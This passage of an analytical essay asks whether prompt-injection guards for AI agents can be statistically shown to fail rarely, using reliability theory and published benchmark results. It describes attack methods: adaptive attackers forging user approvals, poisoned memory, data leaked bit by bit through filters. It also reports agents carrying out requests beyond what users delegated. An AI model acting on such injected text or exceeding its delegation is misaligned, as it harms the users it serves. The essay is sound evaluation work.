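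*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that behaviour too rare to appear in testing will still turn up once enough people use a model. The paper treats direct sampling as the current standard for estimating how often a model produces a rare response, though researchers are developing methods that need fewer samples.

The developer also has to restart the count after every change to the guard. A new model, a new classifier threshold or a reworded instruction can alter how the application responds to any of the attacks. A vendor that updates its model monthly and tests each version from scratch would spend $3 million a year.

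Repairs count as changes too. Suppose an attack gets through after two million trials, and the developer retrains the guard and restarts the test. If the developer repeats this until some version passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A guard that fails once in a million attacks passes the 3-million-attack test one time in 20, so if the developer tests 14 such versions, there is a better than even chance that at least one will pass. Anyone relying on the final result needs to know about the earlier tests that were abandoned.

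### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Safety engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that no existing method could show that complex software meets requirements such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour before it had been in use for a very long time.

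Their best-known argument is Bayesian. It treats the unknown failure rate as an uncertain quantity, begins with a prior (what an observer believes before the test) and updates that belief with the results. They worked in hours of operation, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. Suppose that an observer starts in ignorance, with every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, each rate p keeps a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next k trials are also clean is the weighted average of (1 − p)ᵏ:

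∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1)

When k equals n, this is just over one half, so after n clean trials the odds of at least one failure in the next n are roughly even. The clean run leaves rates around 1/n quite plausible, and a guard with that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in another n attacks. Lower rates are plausible too, and they bring the average down to about 50%.

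For the vendor that faces 365,000 attacks a year, 3 million trials without a failure give an 89% chance of no incident in the next year, but only a 45% chance of none in the next ten years.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also calculated what an informed observer would have to believe. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting another million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. The test added about four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the observer's prior belief.

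They then looked for other sources of confidence and found each one too weak. One is the developer's record. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a development method, and all n earlier products built with it met their targets, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, and few methods have a documented record even that good.

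Another approach is to test the software, repair each fault that appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long test run can provide confidence that it didn't. OpenAI's programme of finding attacks on Atlas and training the agent against them probably faces the same diminishing returns. It can steadily improve the guard without showing how rarely the guard now fails.

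Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year by calculating test durations in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, one copy of the system fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

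Butler and Finelli show that engineers can't avoid such tests by having several separately written programs vote on each output, though they often hope to. Multiplying the programs' failure rates gives a tiny number, but this is valid only if the programs fail independently. To justify multiplying, testers must establish that the programs almost never fail together, and measuring a joint failure rate that low takes about as many trials as testing the whole system.

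They allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives an input but can be tested quickly. The table shows the average time to see one failure if each test lasts a tenth of a second and the requirement is still 10⁻⁹ per ten hours.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
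| 1 per month | 16 days |

A guard against prompt injection resembles the systems near the bottom of the table. The bookkeeper's assistant receives ten hostile invoices a year, so a tester can simulate a century's worth, or 1,000 invoices, in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls aren't slow, and because each test of a slow system usually takes longer to run. They also point out that somebody has to check every answer. Agents can present both problems, since they can spend minutes on a task and produce results that are hard to grade.

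Regulators had already adapted to the difficulty of proving very low software failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini report that the certification document for airliner software prescribed good development practice instead of a numerical error rate, because its drafters had no trusted method of estimating one. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ is therefore a weaker precedent for software than it appears. British nuclear guidelines of the time didn't allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, and that limit is a hundred times higher than one in a million. IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for its strictest band, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

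Other engineers later cited the 1993 argument as if it set a fixed limit on what testing can show, at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that reading because what a tester can show depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. They argue that with enough trials, the main doubt is whether the simulation and the grading can be trusted. This seems right for guards, since a large vendor can more easily buy three million runs than find three million realistic scenarios and a grader that misses nothing.

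### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company would have to run them for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

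That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Measuring a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. If the cars' death rate equaled that of human drivers, the company would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, and observe about 96 deaths, to estimate the rate to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

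By the same formulas, estimating a guard's failure rate of one in a million to within 20% would take about 96 million attacks. A vendor whose update reduced the rate from 1.0 to 0.8 in a million would need about 124 million attacks to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement, even if it knew the old rate exactly.

Low rates of more frequent events take far fewer miles to verify. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for reported crashes, which are about 170 times as common as deaths. Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has analysed more than 270 million autonomous miles, covering operations up to June 2026, and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers have. That is about the distance in RAND's calculation for deaths, but Waymo drove most of those miles while already operating a service, so the evidence came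 too late to inform the decision to start one. The evidence also covers limited conditions, because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026).

### Adding what is known before the test

The main objection to these results is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A car maker has simulations, design reviews and emergency braking systems before its first test drive, and a calculation that uses only the miles driven ignores that knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian analysis can include it, but requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor who has to invent most of them can easily create false confidence.

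In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious level ε, rather than a full prior distribution. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the final claim. Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011, and Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others have extended it, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022).

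Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out this worst case. After a clean test, it places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. Guards there are bad enough to break the claim but good enough to have survived the test. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

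For RAND's question about human-level safety, an assessor who is 90% confident that the car is already a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The next table applies the formula to a guard, with p at one in a million and ε at one in 100 million.

| Prior confidence that the guard reaches one in 100 million | Clean attacks for 95% confidence in one in a million |
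|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% or more | none |

An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no test, so a generous prior can decide the outcome by itself. This risk is somewhat limited because a clean test can never support a claim stronger than ε, and a single failure greatly increases the testing needed. In one example with θ at 90%, Zhao and colleagues find that after one death the car needs 3.9 billion miles to support a claim that would need 1.15 billion under a uniform prior, like the one in the even-odds argument. The car needs more miles because the death is strong evidence against the nearly perfect car that the prior allowed for.

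The method can also carry evidence from one version of a system to the next, but how much carries over depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old car has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the strong prior applied to the old version, and it applies to the new one only to the extent that the assessor believes the new one is no worse.

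### Probability of perfection

A program can also contain no relevant faults, which makes its failure rate zero. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful design and proof are better evidence for this possibility than for any particular small rate. An engineer who has verified a short shutdown program may have good reason to be 70% confident that it is correct, but no reason to choose 10⁻⁷ over 10⁻⁸ as its failure rate.

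This probability of perfection changes the even-odds result. If there is a 70% chance that the program can't fail, there is at least a 70% chance that it will never fail, however long it stays in service. Evidence that the program can't fail supports long-term predictions that testing alone can't support.

The advantage holds even with some doubt about the test. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who suspects that the trials may not be independent. If the assessor assumes the failure rate is at best small but not zero, a long run without failures first raises confidence and eventually lowers it, because so many successes may mean that the test cases were too easy or that the grader was missing failures. If the program might be perfect, confidence levels off instead. With a 70% chance of perfection and a 10% suspicion that the trials are correlated, the worst-case confidence can't rise above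 87.5%. To reach 95%, the assessor would have to reduce that suspicion below about 4% by improving the scenarios and the grader rather than running more trials.

An assessor can't argue that a language model used as a guard is perfect, and would have to argue for a low but non-zero failure rate instead. Salako and Zhao rule out perfection for self-driving software because it relies on machine learning, and attackers have already beaten the models in *BrowseSafe++* and the classifier in Claude Code.

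Zhao and colleagues describe what could justify such a prior for a car. They rely mainly on simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning, so that engineers can verify them by established methods. They would estimate θ from the fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks and later proved to be safe, and would raise it after failure-free simulation. For language-model guards, the history supports only a low θ. If nine out of ten comparable guards had failed more often than their developers hoped, θ would be 10%, and the conservative method would require 5.2 million attacks without a failure, compared with 3.0 million under the plain bound. Simulation would help only if its attacks resembled real ones, and the same doubt applies to the attacks used in the test.

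The register of approved suppliers is a better candidate. A programmer could inspect every line of the short check that enforces it. An assessor who was 90% confident that the check had no fault would need about 750,000 clean trials to claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials, and a computer could run them in minutes without calling a language model. The claim would cover only payments to unlisted accounts. The firm would still depend on the learned guard to stop other fraud, and the guard's developer would have to repeat the millions of trials for every new version.

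## Why open-ended inputs leave the rate undefined

Every trial count so far depends on drawing attacks at random from a known distribution. A guard that reads free text has no such distribution until someone chooses one, and different reasonable choices can give the same guard a failure rate of nearly zero or of 100%.

### Three meanings of a failure probability

Let f(x) be the chance that the guard fails on an input x, and let D(x) be the probability that x is the next input to arrive. The failure probability is the average of f over all inputs, weighted by D:

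failure probability = Σ D(x) × f(x)

Even for a single input, f(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. To study this randomness on its own, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and estimate how often the model produces a rare output. They note that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often failures occur. To get an overall rate, a tester also needs D, which depends on users, suppliers and attackers rather than on the guard.

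Suppose the bookkeeper's guard never fails on legitimate invoices, fails on 1% of standard attacks, and always fails on one unusual wording that nobody has discovered yet. One invoice in a thousand contains a standard attack.

| Quantity | Inputs it covers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary traffic | All the invoices the firm receives | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average over a chosen attack set | A tester's collection of stock attacks | 1 in 100 |
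| Worst case | The input on which the guard is weakest | 1 in 1 |

All three figures are correct. The traffic average predicts the number of incidents as long as next year's mail resembles this year's. But if attackers discover the peculiar wording and use it in all ten hostile invoices the firm receives each year, the same guard will let through ten bad payments a year instead of one a decade.

A low average failure rate does not protect against someone who has found a failing input. Suppose a guard fails on one in a billion randomly drawn inputs, and does so every time it sees them. A test with 3 million random inputs has a 99.7% chance of finding no failures. An attacker who also searched at random, at ten cents a try, would spend an average of $100 million before succeeding. But an attacker can find a failing input for less by improving a near miss or buying one from another attacker,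 then send it repeatedly and succeed every time.

The worst-case failure rate is probably close to 100% for every learned guard in use, so it is too strict to be a useful standard on its own. The success rate of attackers with a stated budget and stated knowledge of the system is more informative, and it can be far from the average over fixed attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports that an email assistant failed on 0.67% of fixed emails but in 96.7% of scenarios once an attacking model could revise its emails.

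Averages over two fixed attack sets can differ almost as much. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection. It never sent the email the attacker wanted when given 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest. If those had been a random sample of attacks, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.07%. In another test, the user asked only for a summary of some messages, one of which claimed that the assistant was already authorised to reply. SecAlign sent a reply in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the Llama model without the extra training. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests gave the model different instructions and the emails claiming authority contained none of the usual injection phrases. But a buyer who saw only the contest result would have greatly underestimated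 how often the model could fail.

The email test also shows that x has to include more than the incoming text. If the user had asked the assistant to answer routine messages, the same reply would have been correct. A tester therefore needs a distribution over users' requests as well as over emails. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), published studies of prompt injection use different agents, attack sets and definitions of success, and they demonstrate a partial reduction in risk but no general solution.

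### Sampling from an enormous number of prompts

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that vendors can't support a claim to catch 99% of attacks. He puts the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a one followed by a million zeros. Testing them all would take longer than the age of the universe, even at a tenth of a second per prompt with a hundred running in parallel.

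The number of possible prompts isn't the obstacle, though, because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the country has a million voters or a billion. Similarly, if a guard stops 99% of 10,000 randomly chosen attacks, its true rate is within about 0.2 points of that. At the speed Schulhoff assumes, a tester could run the 3 million trials needed for a one-in-a-million target in 50 minutes.

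The difficulty is choosing the sample. A pollster can sample from a list of voters or telephone numbers, but nobody has a list of the attacks people will write next year. Random strings of tokens are useless as tests, since almost all are gibberish that no attacker would send. Testers instead collect attacks from publications and contests, or have a model write them. If a guard stopped all 600,000 HackAPrompt attacks, the zero-failure bound would be five in a million, but it would apply only to attacks by similar contestants on similar targets.

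Running more trials can't correct for a kind of attack that is missing from the test set. Suppose 1% of next year's attacks use a trick that isn't in the test set, and the guard fails on half of them. The real failure rate is then at least one in 200, even if the guard passed all 3 million trials.

Schulhoff also makes this point, which is stronger than his argument from numbers. He objects that vendors usually test guards on fixed prompts that people wrote to attack other models, which makes the guards look better than they are. A vendor could still verify a 99% claim about a defined population, such as the known attacks its customers received last month, but couldn't extend that claim to attackers who have studied its product.

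### Attack distributions that change

A pollster can also assume that voters won't change their minds just to prove the poll wrong, but attackers can change their inputs to get past a guard. The attacking model in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment used each refusal to adjust its next attempt. If the assistant declined because a detail was missing, the attacker supplied it in a forged message from the user. If a broad claim of consent failed, it tried narrower ones. It sometimes dated the forged message after an earlier restriction, so that the user appeared to have lifted it.

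The distribution D therefore depends on the guard. Suppose a guard fails on 30% of crude attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions and on 20% of forged approvals. Attackers use the crude ones, so the failure rate is 30%. The developer then trains the guard until it fails on only one crude attack in a million. Attackers switch to forged approvals, and the rate becomes 20%. The training helped, but far less than a test on crude attacks would suggest.

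Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict a shift of this kind, from recognisable injection phrases to false claims about the situation. They tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed some authority for the request. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen email with such a claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. These scores are partly explained by the fact that the classifiers saw only the email, which can't show whether the user gave permission.

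Updating a model also changes which attacks work, though not always as developers intend. According to Schulhoff, this happened twice with Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Each time, outsiders reported a prompt-injection flaw and the company said it had fixed it, but the flaw was still there.

New tools create inputs for which there is no record. If the bookkeeper's firm gives its assistant a long-term memory, an attacker can plant a false agreement in one message and rely on it months later. Memory can also help the defence. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated, but 7.0% when it could see a history of legitimate requests. That history was genuine, however, and an attacker who could influence it might teach the agent to accept more than the user intended.

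### Making rare behaviour common

Some theorists have tried to prove that no defence can be complete. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider training that makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it. They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. These weights apply before the model has read anything. A prompt changes them, because text that the bad component would be much more likely to write is evidence in its favour. If each sentence of such text multiplies the odds by e^β on average, then

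sentences needed for even odds ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ β

With β at 5, an attacker needs 2.8 sentences to bring out a component with a weight of one in a million, and 4.1 for one with a weight of one in a billion. If a developer makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker therefore needs less than a sentence and a half more. Wolf and colleagues estimated values of β between 5 and 20 for Llama models. In their experiment on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, about three sentences were enough to bring out the opposite of its trained "agreeableness". A protective instruction at the start of the prompt delayed this by roughly one sentence.

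The proof requires α to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. It also requires the bad component to behave badly after any prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt becomes. It is uncertain whether real models divide into components like these. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the bad component from a working model, so they substituted a separate copy that they had trained to behave badly.

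The paper acknowledges that a limit on prompt length could protect a model in theory, and it recommends methods that control the model's internal state while it runs. A length limit would do little for the bookkeeper, since any invoice has room for several sentences. The proof covers only the model that generates the text, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt before the model reads it.

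### Filters that judge meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine filters that try to block text according to its meaning. Their argument starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being malicious. Prompts and outputs can contain programs, so no filter can judge all of them correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and input length.

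Their other proof does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to encode its answer in any reversible code, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. Any harmless-looking output might then be a forbidden text in disguise. A filter that has to block every disguised version must block everything, and otherwise it must let everything through. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter must never be wrong, and it covers filters on outputs but not on inputs. A filter that has to be right only most of the time could allow an ordinary sentence because it probably isn't in code.

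For agents, the result matters more for leaks than for payments. A bank won't accept an account number in a secret code, so a guard on the payment tool can read the real destination. Leaked data can stay encoded as long as the recipient can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model limited to two answers can still reveal a secret one bit at a time, if an attacker can question it repeatedly and it follows the coding instructions. A ten-digit account number would take 34 answers. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem and controlling what data untrusted inputs can reach, or allowing only a fixed list of approved inputs and outputs where a very restricted system is acceptable.

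The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicized a broader claim in June 2026, when it announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true mathematical statements that a given set of rules can't prove.

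Vassilev uses statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". Since a policy forbids infinitely many prompts and there are only finitely many short programs, the statement is true of some forbidden prompts. But when n is large, no checker can prove it for any of them. If a checker could, a program much shorter than n bits could search through all possible proofs, find such a prompt and print it, which would contradict the proof.

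The theorem doesn't imply that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, though Vassilev draws that conclusion from it in a single sentence. A guard can block a prompt without determining the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem also holds for a guard that blocks every prompt, which no prompt can evade. Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of every useful guard, but the evidence for it is successful attacks, not this proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) concerns the opposite error, since failing to certify a safe program is a false alarm.

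NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack gets through, until finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have. By that standard, imperfect guards can differ greatly in value. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time against SecAlign and 13.3% against a newer model.

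### Claims that an agent can't check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a simpler impossibility argument, which leads to an actual limit on the failure rate. Suppose an email asks an assistant to pay a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. In one case the approval is real, and in another an attacker has invented it. If everything the assistant can see is the same in both cases, it must pay with the same probability in both. For such a pair of cases,

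attack success rate + share of genuine requests refused = 1

An assistant that pays only one in a million false requests must also refuse 999,999 out of a million genuine ones. More training can't improve this trade-off, because the assistant lacks the information to tell the two apart.

This can set a minimum for a guard's overall failure rate. If one attack in a thousand is indistinguishable from a genuine request, and the firm wants 99% of such requests to go through, the guard will fail on about one attack in a thousand even if it stops every other attack. That is a thousand times the one-in-a-million target.

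The argument doesn't establish that such pairs always exist. An assistant that can look up the approval in the firm's records, verify a digital signature or ask the bookkeeper can tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. Their reply is persuasive for an assistant with broad duties, but less so for one that only pays invoices, because the developer of an invoice assistant can list the few facts that matter and provide a check for each.

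Some restricted designs also allow proofs of security. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves or refutes security properties for 25 example agents. All 25 agents fix a plan before reading untrusted text, and the method doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes.

### Certificates for limited edits

Certified robustness aims to guarantee a guard's behaviour against every attack in a defined class, including those nobody has thought of. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) presents a method for text called erase-and-check. It addresses attacks in which someone adds tokens, often meaningless ones, to a request that a safety filter would block, until the filter lets it through.

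The simplest form of the method handles text added at the end of a prompt. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the method blocks the prompt. So if the filter flags a request on its own, the method also blocks that request when an attacker adds up to d tokens, because one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request.

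The strength of the guarantee depends on the filter. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method had a certified detection rate of 92% on 520 harmful prompts. A smaller model trained for the task detected all 120 of its test prompts. The certificate removes uncertainty about the added tokens, but a tester still has to sample the original requests. Even if the 120 prompts were a random sample, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.5%.

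The number of checks grows quickly for broader classes of edit. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens anywhere, the method has to try every combination of deletions, which means about 1.3 billion versions of a 100-token message with a limit of six tokens. Each extra check also adds another chance of a false alarm. With Llama 2 as the filter and a limit of 20 added tokens at the end, the method wrongly blocked about 3% of safe prompts.

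Limits on edits come from research on image recognition, where an attacker makes changes too small for a person to notice. Kumar and colleagues point out that someone attacking a language model doesn't need to keep changes small. Their certificate covers additions to a harmful request but not changes to the request itself, which they leave to future work. It therefore doesn't cover a paraphrased or translated request unless the filter also recognises the new version.

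The method fits indirect injection even less well. The harmful part of a hostile invoice is a few hidden lines, and the method would have to erase the legitimate text around them, so d would need to be nearly as long as the invoice. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of danger. Changing one digit of an account number can make a genuine invoice fraudulent, and two hostile invoices may have no sentence in common.

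## Tests on fixed sets of attacks

Developers can't sample future attacks, so they often test a guard on a fixed set of attacks written beforehand. They can then compare different guards on the same attacks, and anyone who has the set can repeat the test. Many of the failure rates that AI developers publish come from tests like this.

### How testers build a fixed test

A test of the bookkeeper's assistant would start with an ordinary task, such as paying a week's invoices, in a simulated mailbox and payment account. The tester plants an attack in one invoice and defines the attack's success as something software can check, such as money arriving in the attacker's account. The tester runs the scenario several times, resetting both the mailbox and the account before each run, and repeats the series with the guard switched off.

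Without that last step, a low failure rate is hard to interpret. The guard may have blocked the bad payment, or the model may have ignored the hidden lines. In browser tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that an automated attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the gap between 8.0% and 7.6% could easily be chance. Someone who saw only the 7.6% might have credited the old safeguards with stopping the other 92.4% of attacks, though the model resisted nearly all of them by itself.

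One widely used set of attacks comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models. Gray Swan built the set with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the set then had 28 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

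That selection makes the set harder than a random sample of attacks from the competition, because it leaves out most of the attempts that never worked. It may also leave out the attacks that matter most to a particular operator, because an attack that exploits a quirk of one model won't work on the others.

The attacks also have to stay out of the guard's training data, or the test may measure how well the guard has memorized them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, dealt with this problem in a two-week trial of auto mode, the action classifier in Claude Code. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had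 never seen.

Anthropic reports that on those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version had therefore done more than memorize attacks, but the 2% confirms that a repair can cause new failures. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 7%.

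### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

In the July system card's test of agents that use a web browser, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without a guard and in none with auto mode on. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, where auto mode combines probes that inspect incoming content with a classifier that inspects outgoing actions.

Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, supplied the attacks. Anthropic kept the 129 scenarios out of its models' training and chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack. A program inside each simulated environment checked whether the attack worked. The table gives the results for models with thinking turned on, a setting in which they reason in writing before they act.

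| Model | Successful attempts, no guard | Scenarios with a success, no guard | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

Each scenario allowed ten attempts, so each cell covers 1,290 attempts. The 0.08% is a single success. The 3.70% doesn't quite fit, because 47 successes would be 3.64% and 48 would be 3.72%. A few runs probably gave no valid result, which hardly affects the conclusion. Opus 5 with auto mode had no successful attacks in 1,290 attempts, which puts its failure rate below 0.23% if all the attempts were independent, and below 2.3% if repeated runs of a scenario add no information.

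Those bounds describe the model and the guard together. There is much less evidence about the guard alone, because Opus 5 withstood every attempt in 118 of the 129 scenarios even without it. Auto mode had something to stop in only about 11. If those 11 were a random sample of the attacks that beat the model, stopping them all would show only that auto mode misses fewer than 24% of such attacks. The Mythos 5 results are better evidence, because attacks beat the unguarded model in 71 scenarios and auto mode stopped them in every one. The same calculation gives a bound of 4.1%. Pairing a guard with a weak model therefore tests the guard better, because more attacks get past the model for the guard to catch.

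The Decoder notes that the zero result holds only with auto mode turned on. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 without Anthropic's guards should expect a rate closer to the unguarded 3.70%. That figure is also slightly artificial, since every copy of Claude Cowork runs at least the probes.

Opus 5 may have done better partly because the attacks were old. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it generated its browser attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Those attacks may work better on Opus 4.7's close relative Opus 4.8 than on Opus 5, which would exaggerate the improvement from 31.5% to 3.70%. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 is also newer than Opus 4.7 and did almost as badly as Opus 4.8. But red-teamers who developed new attacks against Opus 5 might well have succeeded in more than 11 scenarios.

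### Different scores for the same model

By September, Gray Swan's set had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reports that single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, 0.4% against Opus 5 and 0.6% against the older Fable 5. The Fable 5.1 figure is rounded up from 0.07%, or five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, that result would put the rate below 0.15%, a limit about 1,500 times the target of one in a million.

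In July, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. The rate doubled in less than six weeks because the test changed. Gray Swan added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks. Anthropic also started to require outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking and biology, and these classifiers pass some requests to an older model. Neither figure is wrong, but an operator who had used the July rate to forecast incidents would now have to double the forecast, although its agent had not changed.

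Results on a coding test changed even more. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the latest ones, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In July, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking on and no probes. In September, the rate was 2.68%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 13 to 27. The rate for Sonnet 5 stayed at about 0.3%.

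The most likely cause is the handover to an older model. Anthropic lists Opus 5, but not Sonnet 5, among the models it tested with this handover in September. The older model can be much weaker. In the July version of the coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time. The same handover probably explains why Fable 5.1, the strongest model on Gray Swan's main set, had a failure rate of 9.26% in the coding test. paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. That isn't true of Gray Swan's main set, where Fable 5.1 itself was answering in four of the five successful attacks.

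Gray Swan also found that the newer Claude models had been thinking in earlier runs that it had labelled "without thinking". This happened because a default setting had changed. Anyone who used the July coding table to decide whether to turn thinking off was relying on a comparison that Gray Swan hadn't made.

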